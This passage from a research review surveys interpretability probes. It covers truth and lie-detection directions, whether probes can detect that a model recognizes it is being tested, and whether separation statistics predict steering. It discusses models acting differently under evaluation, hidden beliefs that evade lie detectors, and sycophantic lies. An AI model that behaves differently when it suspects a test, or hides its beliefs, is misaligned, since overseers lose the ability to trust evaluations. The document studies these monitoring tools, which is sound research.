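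CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all recovered the sentiment well without the extra words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed". So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, some with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels still recovered the sentiment, so the activations still contained it.

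A word shared by both members of a pair can dominate their difference if it changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative". A constant shift for "Banana" would cancel, but this interaction adds a term a·bᵢ·v to the activation, where bᵢ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The normalized difference is then 2tᵢu + 2bᵢv. If u and v are perpendicular and both tᵢ and bᵢ are balanced and unrelated, PCA picks whichever vector is longer. On a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer was the stronger feature in Chinchilla, and PCA and k-means still found it.

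A more realistic distractor was an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may track whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than represent her opinion.

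In another experiment, examples in the prompt showed that Alice answers correctly except when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion on the question at hand. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while answering correctly on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic.

The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions. A single mention of Alice's opinion was also not enough for the unsupervised methods to pick it up in this model. With five mentions, they mostly tracked her opinion, though only some of the CCS probes did.

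In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and solutions to school maths problems. When a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. On political claims labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt was about correctness.

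With unbalanced training data, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution was correct, as the normalization formula predicts. But they did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which the formula does not explain.

Burns has defended CCS by arguing that only a few features behave like truth, so a researcher could find them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Canavan and colleagues tried combining up to 256 random or principal directions, either by consensus or by how well each did on easy labelled questions. This helped with some distractors but was not reliable.

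### Negation and polarity

Even without planted distractors, a truth direction can fail on a change as small as adding "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the supervised probe's accuracy fell by roughly 20% under changes such as negation.

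In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this problem using simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and their negations. They designed each dataset so that little except truth varied. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the first two principal components, computed without labels, clearly separated true statements from false ones. In the smaller 7B model, number comparisons clustered instead by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty".

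In LLaMA-2-13B, the separating directions for statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular further on, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and something like close association. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both mention a closely associated pair, but only the first is true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this with two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains a negation. Let t be +1 for true and −1 for false, and s be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. Leaving out everything else, the activation is

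h = t·g + t·s·r

On affirmative statements alone, the difference of means points along g + r. On negated ones, true and false statements differ by 2(g − r), so along the affirmative direction the gap between them is proportional to

(g + r) · (g − r) = ‖g‖² − ‖r‖²

If r is longer than g, the probe tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements. If g is longer, it works on them, though less well than on affirmative statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes r from the difference of means. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which accounts for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

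In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the general and polarity-dependent directions changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. Whether a researcher concludes that truth directions also hold for negated statements can therefore depend on the layer they study.

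Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that a probe's success under negation depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the probes in that study transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general question-answering benchmarks.

These results also show how a designer can help a label-free method by choosing its contrast pairs. Suppose each pair consists of a statement with truth value t and its negation. The statement's activation contains t·g + t·r. The negation has truth value −t and s = −1, so its activation contains −t·g + t·r. Subtracting the two cancels r and leaves 2t·g, while normalization removes the average effect of the word "not". Marks and Tegmark gave CCS pairs of this kind, and in the larger models its directions transferred to other datasets about as well as supervised ones.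 So CCS can find a direction that generalizes if the pairs cancel the main competing direction. But the designer has to know what that direction is, and pairing statements with their negations would not have removed Alice's opinion.

### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They prompted it to label statements about Spanish vocabulary as "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added or subtracted a direction found in other data. They scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same score on that direction's probe as the average true one. In the table, an effect of 0 means the model's output did not change, and 1 means it responded to false statements exactly as it does to true ones, or the reverse.

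| Source of the direction | Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
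| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The CCS direction changed the verdicts, so it was more than a pattern in stored activations. In the 13B model, it had less effect than the difference of means, even though the probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

The last two rows come from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. The difference of means from this text had a considerable effect on verdicts about truth, although its probe classified true and false statements poorly overall. For the vocabulary statements, truth correlates at 0.95 with the text's probability, so a direction for likely text can act like a truth direction there. The datasets also contain only uncontroversial statements, so they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

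### Transfer between tasks

Recent studies differ on whether models have one truth direction or many. Azizian and colleagues used seven datasets to train probes that predict whether a model's own answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or maths questions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues loosely call near-orthogonal. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.017.

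*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines below 0.15 between directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions in two small models. Each direction came from only 50 examples, so sampling noise probably lowered these values.

Their paper also gives an example of a strong statistic favouring the wrong direction. One direction was the average difference between a question with its correct answer and the same question without an answer. The other compared correct with incorrect answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the first had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 and chose the right answer 27.6% of the time, while the second had a ratio of 10 and was right 66.5% of the time. The first direction mostly represented the presence of an answer, which is very consistent but irrelevant to whether the answer is correct. (Their ratio divides the length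 of the mean difference by the average standard deviation of a coordinate. With 50 examples in 2,304 dimensions, pure noise would already give about √(2,304/50) = 6.8.)

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. But they almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt asked for falsehoods, so that a true statement counted as dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

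Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. But good accuracy after joint training is weak evidence for a general direction, because if each dataset had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the sum of those directions could still classify every dataset. Azizian and colleagues found that joint training did about as well as adding up separately trained probes. A better test is to leave one task out of the training data. When they did this, accuracy on the omitted task dropped substantially, and no weighted sum of the other six probes matched a probe trained on that task.

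Ying and colleagues predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98 using a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. The ordinary cosine gave an R² of 0.56. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, so its success in predicting transfer is unsurprising. The result still shows that probes with a low ordinary cosine can give similar answers.

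Poulis and colleagues found that difficulty also limits transfer. Probes for simple facts about cities worked on negations and pairs of facts, but not on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on these counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city versions reached only 0.57. Asking the model whether the statement was correct made the directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. It also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts.

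Truth directions transfer fairly well among short factual statements in larger models, at suitable layers, but not to every task or kind of lie. The hardest test is a model whose statements contradict its own beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Across 31 models, activation-based detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

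## Case study: probes for whether a model recognizes a test

Developers judge a model's safety largely by how it behaves in tests. If it behaves differently because it recognizes a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

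Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't work well because the question itself suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Models also rarely raise the subject themselves. When Heidari and colleagues gave six open models prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it suspected a test. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the activations. According to a passage quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic suppressed representations of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior".

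### The usual recipe

Nguyen and colleagues used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options (A) and (B). They gave the model every question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer letter. The direction at each layer is the mean activation for answers that affirm a test minus the mean for answers that deny one.

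They evaluated the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark that labels half of these prompts as testing and half as deployment (ordinary use). A prompt's score is the average projection of all its tokens onto the direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.816.

The direction comes from answer letters but the score averages over whole prompts, so a high score need not mean "test". Later studies therefore often report

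max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

An AUROC of 0.3 then counts as much as one of 0.7, and both give a score of 0.2.

### Two studies with opposite trends

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score rises with model size according to a power law, which would let researchers forecast how well future models recognize tests. The correlation between their scores and the logarithm of model size is +0.60.

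*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same questions and scoring set on 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose and fell without a steady trend. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55.

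The main results of the two studies had no models in common, so both studies could be right about the models they tested. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen 2.5, whose scores did not rise with model size, citing reports that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data.

### The same tasks in 36 framings

Both studies used only one wording of the prompts that define the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) varies that wording. It uses six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and pairs each test introduction with each ordinary-use introduction to give 36 framings. The task text after the introduction is byte-identical in every condition, so only the introduction can make the resulting directions differ.

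The table shows three of the framings, with scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same test introduction, which says that an oversight team is monitoring the session, and they differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
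| A model answering calls from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 framings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive in 21 and negative in 15. A researcher who picked one framing could therefore have reported either a positive or a negative trend.

Four models are very few for a correlation. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, so a range this wide is unsurprising. Both published correlations fall inside it, which also means little. Noël checked whether the trends were noise from the choice of scoring prompts by recomputing them on separate halves of the scoring set. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the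 full set. Each framing's trend is therefore repeatable for these four models, but this doesn't show that the trend holds for other models.

Two more model families gave similar results. The correlation over six sizes of Qwen3 ranged from −0.622 to +0.999, and the trend was positive in 67% of framings. The correlation over four sizes of OLMo-2 ranged from −0.843 to +0.995, and the trend was positive in 83% of framings.

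The directions also depended on the framing. Noël compared them in ten models from four families, the smallest with 135 million parameters. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different framings. The tasks hardly matter because each one appears with both introductions, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. A single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set. Each of these directions would look almost perfect by the usual standard of stability.

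Noël also split the directions into a part common to all framings, which accounted for 27.3% of their squared length, a part specific to the test introduction (39.9%) and a part specific to the description of ordinary use (31.5%). The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of framings that share one introduction, and these shares imply a cosine of only about 0.27 for pairs that share neither. Some of the difference between framings probably comes from the wording of the introductions, since the activations are averaged over the whole prompt. But using only the last token gave much the same result, with cosines of 0.98 within a framing and 0.35 between framings.

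### How much of the score belongs to the model

To measure how far such scores can support comparisons between models, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests. The theory divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Suppose that model X scores 0.20 and model Y 0.15 under one framing, while X scores 0.12 and Y 0.19 under another. The difference between the models' averages, 0.16 and 0.17, accounts for only 2% of the variation among the four scores. The difference between the framings' averages accounts for 10%. The other 88% comes from the interaction between model and framing, because the framing changes which model scores higher.

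If a framing raised every model's score equally, comparisons between models would be unaffected. The interaction is what makes them unreliable. With k framings and n sets of scoring prompts, the reliability of a comparison is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw the interaction of model and framing, σ²ₘᵢ the interaction of model and scoring prompts, and σ²ᵣ the remaining variance. The result is 1 if the differences between models would recur under any framing and any prompts, and 0 if they would not recur. Researchers often ask for at least 0.80.

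Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The reliability with one framing and one set of prompts was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If models really differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would raise reliability to 0.80.

The 0.8% figure is specific to these models and framings. The models' share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where ten framings would be enough. All these estimates are imprecise because each family has only four to six models. But in every family, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the difference between models.

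Details that papers seldom report can also affect results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure that all fit its description but differed in, for example, which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in an analysis that added it as another source of variation. During the project, a change in how a file marked line endings reversed the sign of one of the main results.

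### Format and shuffled directions

The scoring set is also confounded, because its testing prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier that uses only which words occur in a prompt, not their order, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The words that distinguished them included "choices" and "would" for testing, and "write" and "message" for deployment. Format is therefore a nuisance attribute that almost perfectly matches the label, and any direction that responds to it will score well.

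The other check measures how well a meaningless direction scores. In the published recipe, the direction is the average of 204 differences, each between two answers to the same question. Noël kept the same procedure but gave each difference a random sign before averaging, which removes the distinction between affirming and denying a test. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to a direction that was not trained on the scoring set.

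Noël ran this check on four Qwen2.5 models in two prompt formats, because Manek's released code contained both and didn't record which one had produced the published scores. The shuffled directions' average score, the noise floor, ranged from 70% of the published score for the 0.5B model (0.148 against 0.211) to 116% for the 7B model (0.220 against 0.190). Three of the models scored at least two standard deviations above the noise floor in only one format (one model in one format, two in the other), and the fourth did so in neither.

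Shuffled directions do so well because the two groups of prompts are far apart in activation space, and because the score takes the best of many layers and counts separation whichever group scores higher. The check shows that most of the score would be there even if the direction had nothing to do with tests, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent being tested.

### What survives, and how far the study reaches

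For the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, Noël could correct only for the advantage of choosing the best layer. This advantage made up about 30% of a typical score but hardly varied with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and model size from +0.600 to +0.561, so the published trend still holds. The shuffled-direction check would have required running all 15 models again. Nobody has repeated the study with other framings.

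Manek's main finding was that the best layer in Qwen 2.5 was near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models but near the start of the 14B and 32B models. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so the position of the best one is too uncertain to establish that it shifts with model size.

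High scores in small Qwen models also don't necessarily mean that benchmark questions leaked into the training data. A leak should raise scores under every framing, but in Noël's data the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under only 18 of the 36 framings.

Noël carried out the study alone and wrote the framings, and another researcher's framings might vary less. The main reliability estimates come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, although the later tests included models of up to 32 billion. Noël's framings come before a task and describe it as a test or ordinary use, whereas the published recipe uses answers to questions about testing, so the 36 framings are not variations on that recipe. The study included no interventions, so it does not show whether any of these directions affects what a model does.

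### Designs that meet some of the objections

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how format affects these probes in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests, classified 94.5% of user requests as tests once a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in a formal style without that format had almost no effect. Training the probe on both formats for both labels reduced the error to 7.2%.

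This answers the objection about format better than the usual recipe does, but only in one model. Devbunova's training and test examples also came from the same few sources, so the new probe may have learned to recognize those sources.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, computed directions with the usual recipe and tested them on Devbunova's data without training on it. In ten Gemma models, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, which is better evidence of transfer. The average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, however, so choosing the best layer on the same data may explain part of the result. They also added instructions to the prompts of the original scoring set and found little change in AUROC, but instructions added to both groups alike would leave the difference in format between them.

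Held-out datasets do not remove the problem if their tests differ from their user messages in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested their direction on several benchmarks and collections of user requests, and Heidari and colleagues tested theirs on honesty questions and user chats. In both cases the tests still looked different from the user messages. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their probe wrongly classified some user requests as tests when the requests resembled maths problems.

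Both teams also compared their directions with random ones. For Nguyen and colleagues, random directions at the chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.517. This comparison is easier to beat than Noël's, because the random directions were tested only at that layer, not at whichever of the 80 layers suited them best. If 0.517 is an average, individual random directions could still separate the groups strongly, since they are as likely to rank the groups one way as the other and their AUROCs would average out near 0.5. Heidari and colleagues' direction came from 16 prompt pairs with one basic contrast, "You are talking to a real user" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so their study doesn't address the choice of wording. Nguyen and colleagues tried six training sets, whose directions reached AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 in the same model. They continued with one of the six, although the spread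 suggests that the choice matters.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes on passages from three models' written reasoning instead of contrasting benchmarks with chats. Another language model labelled the passages by whether they mentioned a possible test. The probes were 93% to 95% accurate on passages from new prompts. But passages that mention a test contain words like "testing", so a classifier based on words alone might also do well.

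Steering experiments address the causal question that Noël left open, with mixed results:

- Nguyen and colleagues told a model to hide its knowledge in a test of dangerous capabilities. Steering with their direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.
- Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned being tested from 17.7% to 57.9% or 0.8%, depending on the sign. Suppressing the direction made Qwen3-32B carry out more harmful requests but QwQ-32B fewer.
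- Heidari and colleagues raised the average rating of how clearly models showed awareness of a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Before steering, the direction's score on a prompt barely predicted that rating.
- Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once, which lowered the model's own AUROC at telling test transcripts from real ones by 0.123. A random vector changed it by 0.009. In three other models, steering a single layer changed it by at most 0.017.

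Of these results, the comparison with a random vector is the best evidence that a particular direction affects the model's output. It doesn't help answer the question that started the dispute, whether larger models recognize tests better, because a direction can affect each model's behaviour even if the models' ranking by AUROC changes under another framing.

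## Whether separation predicts successful steering

Some of the usual statistics may predict how well a direction steers the model, although they do not measure its effect on the output. If vectors from well-separated data reliably steer better, then separation is linked to something the model does. This is the best evidence in favour of the statistics, although the studies disagree.

### From PCA plots to a slope

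Researchers first judged separation by eye. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the method that most later studies use. Each contrast pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the answer letter "A" and once by "B", and the steering vector is the difference in mean activations at the letter. They also plotted the activations on principal components to check whether a dataset was likely to give a useful vector.

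The points on such a plot always separate by letter. In a good dataset they should also separate by whether the answer shows the behaviour. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this second separation was missing at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. It appeared for all seven behaviours in the study from about a third of the way through the model, so the study could not test whether steering fails on a dataset without it.

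Steering mostly worked. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. However, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers as more sycophantic. Multiple-choice questions and free text can therefore give different results for the same vector.

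Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering success as "steerability". A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour. They averaged this difference over the test set at each of seven multipliers of the steering vector, from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these averages. For example, if the average difference rises from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 3 at a multiplier of 1, steerability is 2.

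Tan and colleagues measured the slope on 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. It varied widely from question to question. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. They call such questions anti-steerable.

Part of the variation came from a problem called steerability bias, in which a vector works better when the matching answer has a particular letter or is a particular word. Suppose each unit of the multiplier raises the matching answer by 0.5 relative to the other, and also raises A by 1.5 relative to B. The slope is then 2 on questions where A matches the behaviour and −1 on questions where B does. If each letter matches half the time, the average slope is 0.5, but on half of the questions steering shifts the model away from the matching answer.

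Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No", while which answer letter was easier differed between datasets. The training data did not cause these biases in any simple way, because Tan and colleagues had balanced how often each letter, or "Yes" and "No", appeared as the answer. Balancing cancels the letter's direct effect in the difference of means, but the resulting vector may still lead later layers to favour one letter. In many datasets, most of the variation in how well steering worked remained unexplained.

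Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation of steerability across datasets was 0.77 between the two models, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The cause may therefore lie in the datasets and the activations they produce.

### Agreement and separation in one model

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) did so for 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, as did datasets with a higher d′ along the steering vector.

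In Braun's thesis, which extends this work, the average pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets. It was more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because the differences pointed in more varied directions and cancelled when averaged. If all differences have the same length, agreement is the inverse of this ratio, which gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. The noise floor for 250 pairs is about 0.06, so even the least steerable datasets probably had some consistent direction.

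The thesis also measured separation along two directions fitted to the same activations, one by logistic regression and one by linear discriminant analysis. Both separated the classes almost completely, even in the least steerable datasets. This is unsurprising because a classifier could separate even random labels with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

Another experiment compared seven types of prompt, which combined up to three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same dataset, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from every type moved the model in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of questions were anti-steerable.

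Vectors that point in such different directions can steer equally well if the output responds mainly to one component they share. Two vectors with a cosine of c can both have a cosine of up to √((1 + c)/2) with a third. For c = 0.07 this is 0.73, so two nearly perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close to the direction the output mainly responds to. But the steering vectors did not affect each question in the same way. The correlation between the effects of two prompt types was often above 0.8 across datasets but much more mixed, and sometimes negative, across individual questions. Good steering therefore does not show that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour.

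Directional agreement helped predict which datasets would steer well under one prompt format, but it did not help in choosing the format. Adding instructions or examples made the pair differences agree much more closely. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to give a vector whose cosine with the full-data vector was above 0.95. Every pair then contains the same two instructions, which probably add the same shift to each difference. Steering did not improve, though the test questions all used the plain format, which may have put vectors from the other formats at a disadvantage.

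### Thirty-eight datasets and six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the broadest test, using 26 datasets about personality and attitudes, five about truthfulness and seven about safety, on two models from each of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. For every dataset and layer, they computed the steering vector and four statistics on half of the data and measured steerability on the other half.

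Besides the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement, they tried two statistics of shape. Manifold capacity is high if the two classes remain separable after a random projection onto few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability.

| Statistic | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
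|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With all models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a linear fit accounts for 58% of its variance.

Separation and steerability might be correlated only because middle layers do better on both, whatever the dataset. To test this, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both the statistic and steerability and correlated what remained, which compares datasets at the same layer. They also controlled for the dataset, which compares layers within the same dataset. The signal-to-noise ratio still correlated with steerability under each control, though its rank correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled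 for the dataset. The effective sample is smaller than the number of observations, because neighbouring layers give similar results and there are only 38 datasets.

The top two statistics are also not independent evidence. If the two members of a pair vary independently and all pair differences have similar lengths, then

directional agreement ≈ √(S / (1 + S))

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. The four-pair honesty example had S = 4, which gives the agreement of 0.89 found there. Pairs that share a question do not vary independently, so the match is looser in real data.

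More seriously, differences in vector length may create some of the correlation. The vectors keep their original lengths, so a multiplier of 1 means a larger push in a dataset with a larger mean difference. If the model responds roughly linearly, doubling a vector's length doubles its steerability without improving its direction. The squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio.

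On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the numerator alone with steerability. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only −0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 in Llama 3.2 3B. The full ratio's correlations in those two Llama models were 0.70 and 0.65, so raw length cannot explain the result there, though relative length might. The ratio divides by the variance, so it measures the size of the push relative to the usual variation at that layer, and later layers may respond more strongly to a relatively larger push. Giving every vector the same relative length would test this.

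### What the synthetic test assumes

To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the right direction. Each activation is

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the planted feature and the other vᵢ are background features, of which a random 20 to 120 are active at a time. The average of α is higher by Δ in positive examples than in negative ones, while the background has the same distribution in both. In 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the cosine of the mean difference with v₀ was 0.91. The ratio correlated weakly with the number of active features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features overlapped. They conclude that separation predicts steering because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true feature.

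But the set-up almost guarantees this correlation. Since nothing except α differs between the classes on average, the mean difference is Δv₀ plus sampling noise. If T is the total variance of the two classes and n the number of pairs, the noise has a squared length of about T/n and is nearly perpendicular to v₀. Then

S ≈ Δ²/T + 1/n

cos² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + T/n) = 1 − 1/(nS)

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 corresponds to a cosine of 0.71 and a ratio of 0.025 to a cosine of 0.95. The ratio determines the cosine because sampling noise is the only source of error, so every vector would be right with enough pairs.

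Real contrast pairs may also differ in a companion of the concept. Suppose that a second feature v₁, perpendicular to v₀, has a gap Γ between the classes. With plenty of data, the mean difference is Δv₀ + Γv₁, and

S ≈ (Δ² + Γ²)/T

cos = Δ / √(Δ² + Γ²)

If Δ = 1 and Γ = 3, the companion makes the signal-to-noise ratio ten times as large, while the cosine with the planted feature falls from nearly 1 to 0.32. The synthetic test therefore supports using the ratio to check whether there are enough data when the contrast isolates the right feature, but it gives no evidence that real contrasts do. Armstrong and colleagues' direction for the mere presence of an answer had a higher ratio than their direction for correctness, as we would expect from this calculation.

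### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, came to the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, social types such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they collected activations on five prompts that encourage it and five that do not, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the steered model's free-text answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

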